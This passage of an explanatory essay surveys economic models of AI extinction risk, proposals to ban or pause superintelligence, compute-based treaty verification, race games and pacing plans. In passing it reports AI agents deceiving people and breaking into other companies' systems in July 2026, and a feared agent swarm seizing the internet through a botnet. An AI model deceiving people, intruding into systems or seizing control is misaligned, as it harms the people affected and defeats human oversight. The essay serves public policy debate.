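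In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about its technology both by scaling it up, which can't be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that a cap on scale that changes as evidence arrives gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows or wants. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later, which is useful given that companies have loosened their own safety pledges. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar answer for risky research, combining a fixed tax with a hard limit on experiments.

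A cap's effectiveness depends on how well scale is measured, which was also the weak point of the 2023 pause letter. Other economists prefer rules that rely less on setting a limit beforehand. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then approve or withdraw the system based on the trial's results. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Neither approach helps much with the risk of extinction, because the trial itself could cause it and no one would be alive afterwards to hold the company liable.

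### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction faster growth would be worth. In one example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones describes the risk figures as "completely made up". Over 40 years, the cumulative risk is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), but the survivors are about 55 times richer.

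Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much extra income raises welfare. Jones starts from the value Americans implicitly place on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person spends in a year. If death counts as 0 and life at today's income counts as 6, a 67% chance of survival is worth accepting only if the survivors' welfare would be at least 6 ÷ 0.67, or about 9.

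Economists use a number called risk aversion to measure how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. When it equals 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Welfare then reaches 9 when people are about 19 times richer, so a 55-fold gain is more than enough to justify the 33% risk. When risk aversion equals 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and welfare never exceeds 7, however rich people become. Even unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of at most one in seven, so it could not justify the 33% risk.

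Jones's society can also stop using the AI at any time. It should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is larger than the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. At first, 10% growth divided by a 1% risk gives 10, which is larger than the 6 years of spending that a year of life is worth. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, and it rises faster when they are more averse to risk.

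| Risk aversion | Best length of use | Gain in income | Cumulative risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the comparison is 5 against 6, and the best choice in every row is not to use the AI at all. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%, and estimates of the total risk differ much more than that.

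AI might also lengthen lives. In a second model, Jones assumes that society takes a single risk when it adopts the AI. Afterward, people live either 100 years on average, as they would have without it, or 200. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
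| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, going from fast growth to unlimited wealth barely changes the acceptable risk, but doubling lifespans raises it greatly. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, whereas extra years of life can be weighed directly against the years they would lose. Someone who doubts that AI will cure ageing should therefore tolerate far less risk than someone who expects it to.

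Jones points out two limits of his model. It treats a certainty that 10% of people will die as equal to a 10% chance that everyone will, which many people would reject. It also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow pauses. In 2025 he corrected an error in his code and reported that some pauses were optimal after all.

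### Lives lost while waiting

For years Bostrom argued that preventing human extinction should take priority over almost everything else, because so many people could live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

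His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately lengthens the average life if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, the same as the cumulative risk in Jones's example.

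Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. The table gives the delay that maximises the expected remaining life of people alive today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
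| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance that people die before the cure arrives. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. People who die during the year of waiting would have had an 80% chance of living to benefit from the cure, so the loss is also about 2 points, and the best delay is short.

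But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough to be unlikely to die soon. The yearly loss from a short delay is therefore about 0.6 points instead of 2. With real death rates and some allowance for ageing, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about ten years in this example instead of eight months. With a starting risk of 10%, the median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers, it gives about four years instead of none. His simplification matters less for delays of several decades, because many more of the people alive today would be dying each year by then.

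Other assumptions change the best launch date just as much. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and so more reason to want an early launch, and Bostrom notes that a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry more. He also says that reliable anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify waiting as long as 50 years.

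Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the real system, but this is a guess. The pause would come when competition is probably fiercest. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead. He also warns that badly designed pauses could push the work into secret programmes or become permanent bans.

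The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's attitude reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper ignores future generations and does not discuss consent. He thinks that few people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and that developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before building superintelligence. An early launch would impose the gamble on people who don't want it, including those too young to benefit much from haste.

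A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had counted only people alive at the time, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole truth, but thinks the view is worth working out as one part of a broader one. Another commenter defended the narrower focus on the grounds that people have fewer children than ever and do little about distant problems. Even if people do behave this way, that doesn't settle whether they would agree to risk everyone's life.

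Counting future people usually strengthens the case for waiting, because the loss from a delay of some decades is tiny compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live. Jones found an exception in which AI halves the death rate while births continue as before, so the population grows faster permanently. In that case, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk of extinction above 90%.

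Delay is worthwhile only if it also makes AI safer. If the risk never falls, launching at once is the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula, even when the chance of extinction is 95%, because people would die during the delay with no gain in safety. Those who want a pause therefore need a credible account of what researchers would achieve during it, and opponents need a reason to think the same research would happen without one.

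## Should the development of superintelligence be prohibited?

Most people who call for a ban on superintelligence would lift it once certain conditions were met, so they are asking for a delay of unknown length. They disagree about what to forbid, who should enforce the ban and what should end it. If the United States and China both wanted a ban, they could probably enforce it for some years, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Enforcement would get harder as training became more efficient. President Trump, however, has promised to encourage superintelligence.

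### Five proposals

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, whose signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but does not say who would enforce the prohibition. Stuart Russell, who signed, says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that it puts the burden of proof on developers, much as drug regulators do. But the prohibition would be permanent if scientists never agreed, and AI researchers' estimates of the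 danger currently differ widely.

ControlAI wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from building AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Its staff say such AI could arrive before 2030 and no method exists to control it. In its main public appeal, ControlAI does not specify who would enforce the ban or what conditions would end it. PauseAI has a more specific proposal. It wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve large training runs and new releases.

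The most detailed text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, the later rounds of training that adapt an existing model. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body would carry out inspections. Other countries would join later.

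These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would bar companies from training a new model with even a tenth of that compute, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also expected that, by the time a treaty took effect, better algorithms would allow a training run at the limit to produce a much more capable model.

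Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September 2026. The ban covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' summary reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The pause covers "advanced" AI, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the government would adjust every year. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or release any they had held back, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

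After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Where the line falls | Enforcer | What would lift it |
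|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | None named | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| ControlAI | Building superintelligence anywhere | AI more powerful than any person, company or nation | None named | No condition named |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general-purpose systems | Size and power of the model | International agency | Knowing how to build them safely and under democratic control |
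| MIRI | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ operations | US-Chinese council and a technical body | Agreement that development can be safe |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | Developing or releasing superintelligence | AI that exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity | New federal department | Nothing; the ban is permanent |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Developing advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations | The same department | A working department with safety rules |

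Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improves its chances, and Sanders wants the new majority to take up the ban and the pause. Trump could still veto them.

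### Banning something nobody has built

A law against superintelligence needs a test that an inspector can apply. The definitions above would give different answers, because the Future of Life Institute's measures intellect and ControlAI's measures power. Even the sponsors of the American bill changed their definition within three weeks. When Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned artificial general intelligence as well. The later version covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. Neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, and the best chatbots may be much closer to the line if it is with an average person.

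President Trump has added to the confusion. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations that American documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

A ban could also cover warning signs of superintelligence, which evaluators can test for now. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. But existing models can already deceive people, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026. If officials applied the deception clause strictly, they could outlaw products that millions of people use. Otherwise,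 they would have to decide how much deception is too much.

The other way is to limit compute, as MIRI's draft does. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until training ends. A compute limit is less accurate, though, because it forbids a lot of harmless training and could miss a small model that turned out to be dangerous. To compensate, the draft would let the head of the technical body change the limits in an emergency for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

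### How inspectors could check

Chips are much easier to count than models, which are computer files that anyone can copy and hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would record new chips as they left the factory. Governments would find chips already in use by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored data centres.

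Rough arithmetic shows why the chip limit is so tight. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so sixteen of them would take about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster of 130 chips, worth about $4 million, could do it in three months. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 13,000 chips, which would cost some $400 million and use as much electricity as a small town. A violation just over the 10²⁴ limit would be fairly easy to hide, but a run on the larger scale would be much harder to hide.

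Developers would also have to report every run above 10²² operations and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each run, and the technical body could examine the model partway through and stop the run.

Inspectors in the data centres would check that the chips were doing what their owners had reported. Most chips would be running existing models for customers, which the treaty allows. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between them. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of the checking. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, it would have to close.

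The draft treaty would let a superpower accused of cheating block an inspection of its own territory. Any member could request an inspection at short notice, but the executive council would have to approve it unanimously, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. The Biological Weapons Convention shares this weakness. If an inspection were blocked, the accuser would have to rely on its own spying, which the draft explicitly allows, and then on sanctions or withdrawal.

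More efficient training would weaken the compute limits even if everyone obeyed them. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, more efficient chips and ways of training a model across scattered computers. This is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't track ideas through factories or electricity use, and would depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers. As a precedent, MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Many AI researchers would find such a rule intolerable.

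Open models cause a different problem, because a treaty can't recall the copies people already have. Scher and colleagues mention two free-to-download models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, that used slightly more compute than their limit allows. The treaty would make it illegal to train successors to these models, but it wouldn't prevent people from adapting existing copies. Sixteen H100s outside any monitored data centre could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. Each year without a treaty, developers release stronger models that inspectors could never remove from circulation.

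Scher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their own scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then, but that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. This judgement seems reasonable for very large training runs, but much less certain for small ones and for research.

Another worry is that a project in a country that had not signed could develop superintelligence. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect such projects without every country's consent. Its draft agreement allows members to respond with trade restrictions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. These threats might work against a small country, but striking a nuclear power's data centre would risk a war.

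### Would rival countries comply?

The most common objection to a ban is that China would go ahead regardless. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, from Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba.

Whether rivals would comply with a prohibition depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is, as a simple game shows. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. A country gets 10 for winning the race, −5 for losing it, and 0 if both hold back. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either builds superintelligence, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by 100.

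If the rival holds back, racing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, about 9%. If the rival races, holding back is worth −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −5 − 95*p*. Racing is worth 2.5 − 102.5*p*, because the average of winning and losing is 2.5. That is better than holding back by 7.5(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Racing gives the country a chance of winning, and the rival's project endangers both countries either way.

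| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Only your country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +8.9 | +1.5 | −6.0 |
| 5% | 0 | +4.5 | −2.6 | −9.8 |
| 20% | 0 | −12.0 | −18.0 | −24.0 |

At 1% both countries are better off racing. At 5% each country still races, though both would prefer that neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 9% there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries race and one where both hold back, because in either case neither country gains by switching alone.

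Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what each country expects the other to do. At a 20% risk, a country should hold back unless it thinks the rival is more than 67% likely to be racing in secret. At a 10% risk, racing becomes the better choice once that likelihood passes 13%. Verification matters because even governments that sincerely want a ban could end up in a race if they couldn't check on each other. The closer the risk is to the 9% threshold, the less suspicion it takes to cause one.

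The payoffs are invented, and the game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. It might add some if competition makes both countries careless. Suppose the risk is 20% when one country races and 30% when both do. Joining a rival in the race is then worth −28 and holding back is worth −24, so a country should hold back even if its rival races.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a more detailed version of this game. They assume that a country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe and one that pauses runs none. They also allow for one country being ahead and for the loser sharing some of the benefits. The worse governments think losing control would be, the better a moratorium serves their own interests. Both race if they think losing control would do little harm, and both pause, without needing to trust each other, if they think it would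 be very bad.

In between, Roussel and colleagues find two other possibilities. In one, both countries want a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, as in the simple game above 9%. In the other, the leader pauses out of caution while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage or when nobody can be sure of winning. It is hardest to sustain when the two countries are almost level, which is discouraging because American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

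The model supports a ban less strongly than it first appears to. In it, a country that pauses can still develop superintelligence safely and win, so a leader gives up relatively little by being careful. A treaty that bans superintelligence for everyone removes the chance to win. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic, citing expert warnings and opinion polls that suggest people see a growing danger. But governments would make this choice, and Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He puts a high value on winning and seems to think catastrophe unlikely, and in the game, racing is the rational choice for a country that believes this. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI-safety startup, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk and that it is too early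 to give up on international policy, but neither the US nor China has offered the other a ban.

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States halted without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The China objection therefore applies more strongly to the Sanders-Casar bill than to MIRI's treaty, because the bill would pause American companies first while diplomats sought agreements abroad. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry, among others, had objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international deal. The sponsors also want export controls, which could slow foreign developers in the meantime.

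MIRI's staff describe a gradual route to a treaty. The two governments would start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips, and later warn each other before major training runs, before finally negotiating limits. Yet *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not get clearer before it is too late. The gradual route gives each country time to learn whether the other keeps its word, but the models keep improving in the meantime.

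### How a ban would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how a ban should end, a question most proposals treat only briefly. Finke surveyed weapons and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. Most contained rules only for countries that wanted to leave early.

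Finke argues that a good condition for relaxing an AI treaty should track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave countries some control over their own affairs, and have worked before in other treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is clear, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race as soon as it passed. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it. Governments could instead list research problems that scientists must solve first, such as proving mathematically that a system can't produce certain kinds of harm. Such a list would be easier to check, but solving every problem on it might still not make AI safe.

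The Future of Life Institute's condition has the same problem as the expert council, since someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many dissenters are too many. Public support is no easier to establish, because answers to polls on AI change a lot with the wording, and the signatories don't say which country's public must agree. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would lobby to end the prohibition early, and Finke points out that others might work to keep a treaty in force after it was no longer needed.

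If NATO's members and China limit training compute, Finke recommends, as a compromise, that the limits last for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. That would give them time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up.

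MIRI would require twelve months' notice so that the other members could make sure the departing country had lost the means to build superintelligence. A longer notice period protects the countries that stay, but a shorter one makes it safer to join. Neither would stop a government that had decided to break the treaty. Finke warns that countries are more likely to cheat if a treaty leaves them too little freedom.

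A ban might also slow the research that would justify lifting it, if Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from testing the real system. MIRI's draft lets the technical body authorise special training runs for safety work, but researchers would still have no superintelligence to study. MIRI would reply that people can't yet study one safely.

### Lost benefits and the power of the enforcer

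Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, called the Sanders-Casar plan "a profound mistake". In a statement from ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and the Future of Life Institute's signatories want controllable tools for health, energy and education.

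These replies work better for the ban than for the pauses. Few of the benefits people expect in the next few years require a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. But a general-purpose model that helps chemists today may also be a step towards superintelligence, and a compute limit would block both kinds of progress. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, cost companies and investors money, and surrender the American lead. They think the risk of extinction outweighs these losses. A reader who puts that risk at 0.1% instead of 10% could reasonably conclude the opposite.

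Conservative critics worry more about who would hold the power. Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers should be taken seriously, but objects to a cabinet department that could decide which advanced systems may exist, order developers to remove abilities and supervise the destruction of models. It warns that politicians could use the department for their own ends. This is a serious concern with any licensing body, particularly one that answers to a president, because AI systems now influence what people read and believe. Casar argues in the department's defence that no other industry sets its own limits on risk through voluntary promises.

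Some critics on the left share the concern about power but doubt the danger used to justify a ban. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger lies with the "technofascists" who control the software. On this view, banning superintelligence does nothing about surveillance or automated warfare, which existing systems already make possible. MIRI's staff concede that their proposed treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more, since whoever controlled a superintelligence would face no checks.

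Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse the bill and called for "a more measured approach". He also supports a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader. Under MIRI's draft, such a deal would let the two governments control the limits for every country that joined, and other members could not change those limits unless both governments agreed.

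## Could AI progress be slowed without being stopped?

Pacing means slowing frontier AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Unlike in a pause, companies can keep training more capable models, but they have to wait, or show that their safeguards are good enough, before taking the next step. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both now argue for it. A law that bound every American frontier company could probably slow them down, but people disagree about how to measure progress. Companies' voluntary delays have mostly lasted weeks.

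### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people from the leading companies signed on the first day. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

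The signatories asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. They argued that the world lacks such tools and that society may need "the option to buy time", a phrase quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Someone who opposed a slowdown in July could still sign, because the tools would have to exist before an emergency to be useful.

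Governments that wanted to control the pace of several companies at once would need a way to measure progress, outsiders who could check the measurements, and the legal power to act on them. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have since made proposals on all three.

### Pausing when a test fails

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop the relevant work, other companies would stop similar work, and everyone would resume once adequate safeguards were in place. The paper set out four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause together, or hire the same auditor and all pause if one company's model failed. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

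The safety policies that companies began publishing that year contained similar triggers. The leading companies have since weakened theirs, often citing their rivals. A shared trigger would remove that excuse, but as the 2023 paper warned, competitors who agree to stop work may break antitrust law.

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents in the July break-in had worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

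He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This explains how researchers would use a delay, but it doesn't show that 2026 is the right time to slow down, since they would learn even more from next year's models.

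The September plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, which Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. That agreement might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

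China makes the plan harder to carry out. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about six or seven months. By Amodei's reasoning, the United States could not gain a year or two by slowing down alone without falling behind China.

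That changes if slowing frontier AI development in the US also slows China. ChinaTalk argues that it would, because Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. This is plausible, but no one has tested it. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing and got no clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead, they will never think it is the right time to slow down.

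On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for American legislation:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block the training, internal use or release of one that was too dangerous.
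- Every frontier company would have to admit resident evaluators.
- A much stronger new model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period was over.
- Companies could pass set levels of capability only if they had safeguards to match.

The government's power over training and internal use goes further than a rule about products. Amodei wants all this in law because he thinks that is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance" (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

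### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which prevents a runaway chain reaction.

Suppose a company would need six months to build its next model with the help of its newest one, and that its researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the newest model as with the previous one. If they have to wait 75 days before using the newest model, they spend the first two and a half months working with the previous one and finish only what would have taken about 1.7 months with the newest. The rest takes another 4.3 months, so the next model arrives after 6.8 months instead of six, a delay of about 14%.

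Now suppose the newest model makes researchers ten times as fast, so that with its help they could build its successor in a month. During the wait they would do only a quarter of the work, and the successor would take 3.25 months, more than three times as long. The wait would barely slow progress at its present pace, but it would greatly slow an intelligence explosion.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a "much stronger" model, because a company could avoid the rule by making several smaller upgrades, each just below the threshold. Safety research is also hard to separate from other work, as the history of training on human ratings shows. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the rule to itself and exempts work on alignment and security, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work is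 exempt.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity debate

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would agree on the limit, raise it as safety methods and human abilities improve, and pass each threshold only after showing adequate safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

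OpenAI has proposed limits on superintelligence because even a system that tried to do what people wanted could slip out of human control if it went far beyond what people could understand. The company thinks society should decide how far is too far, but the Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that it left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

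OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before a model learns to chat or write code, it learns to predict the next token (word fragment) in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a short text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, a kind of average probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token 50% would have a perplexity of 2.

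Researchers usually report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss is better. A perplexity of 4 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 gives about 0.69. The table combines OpenAI's figures, published in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), with the abilities listed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
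|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model began answering long-open mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not known; Pachocki expects further powerful abilities |

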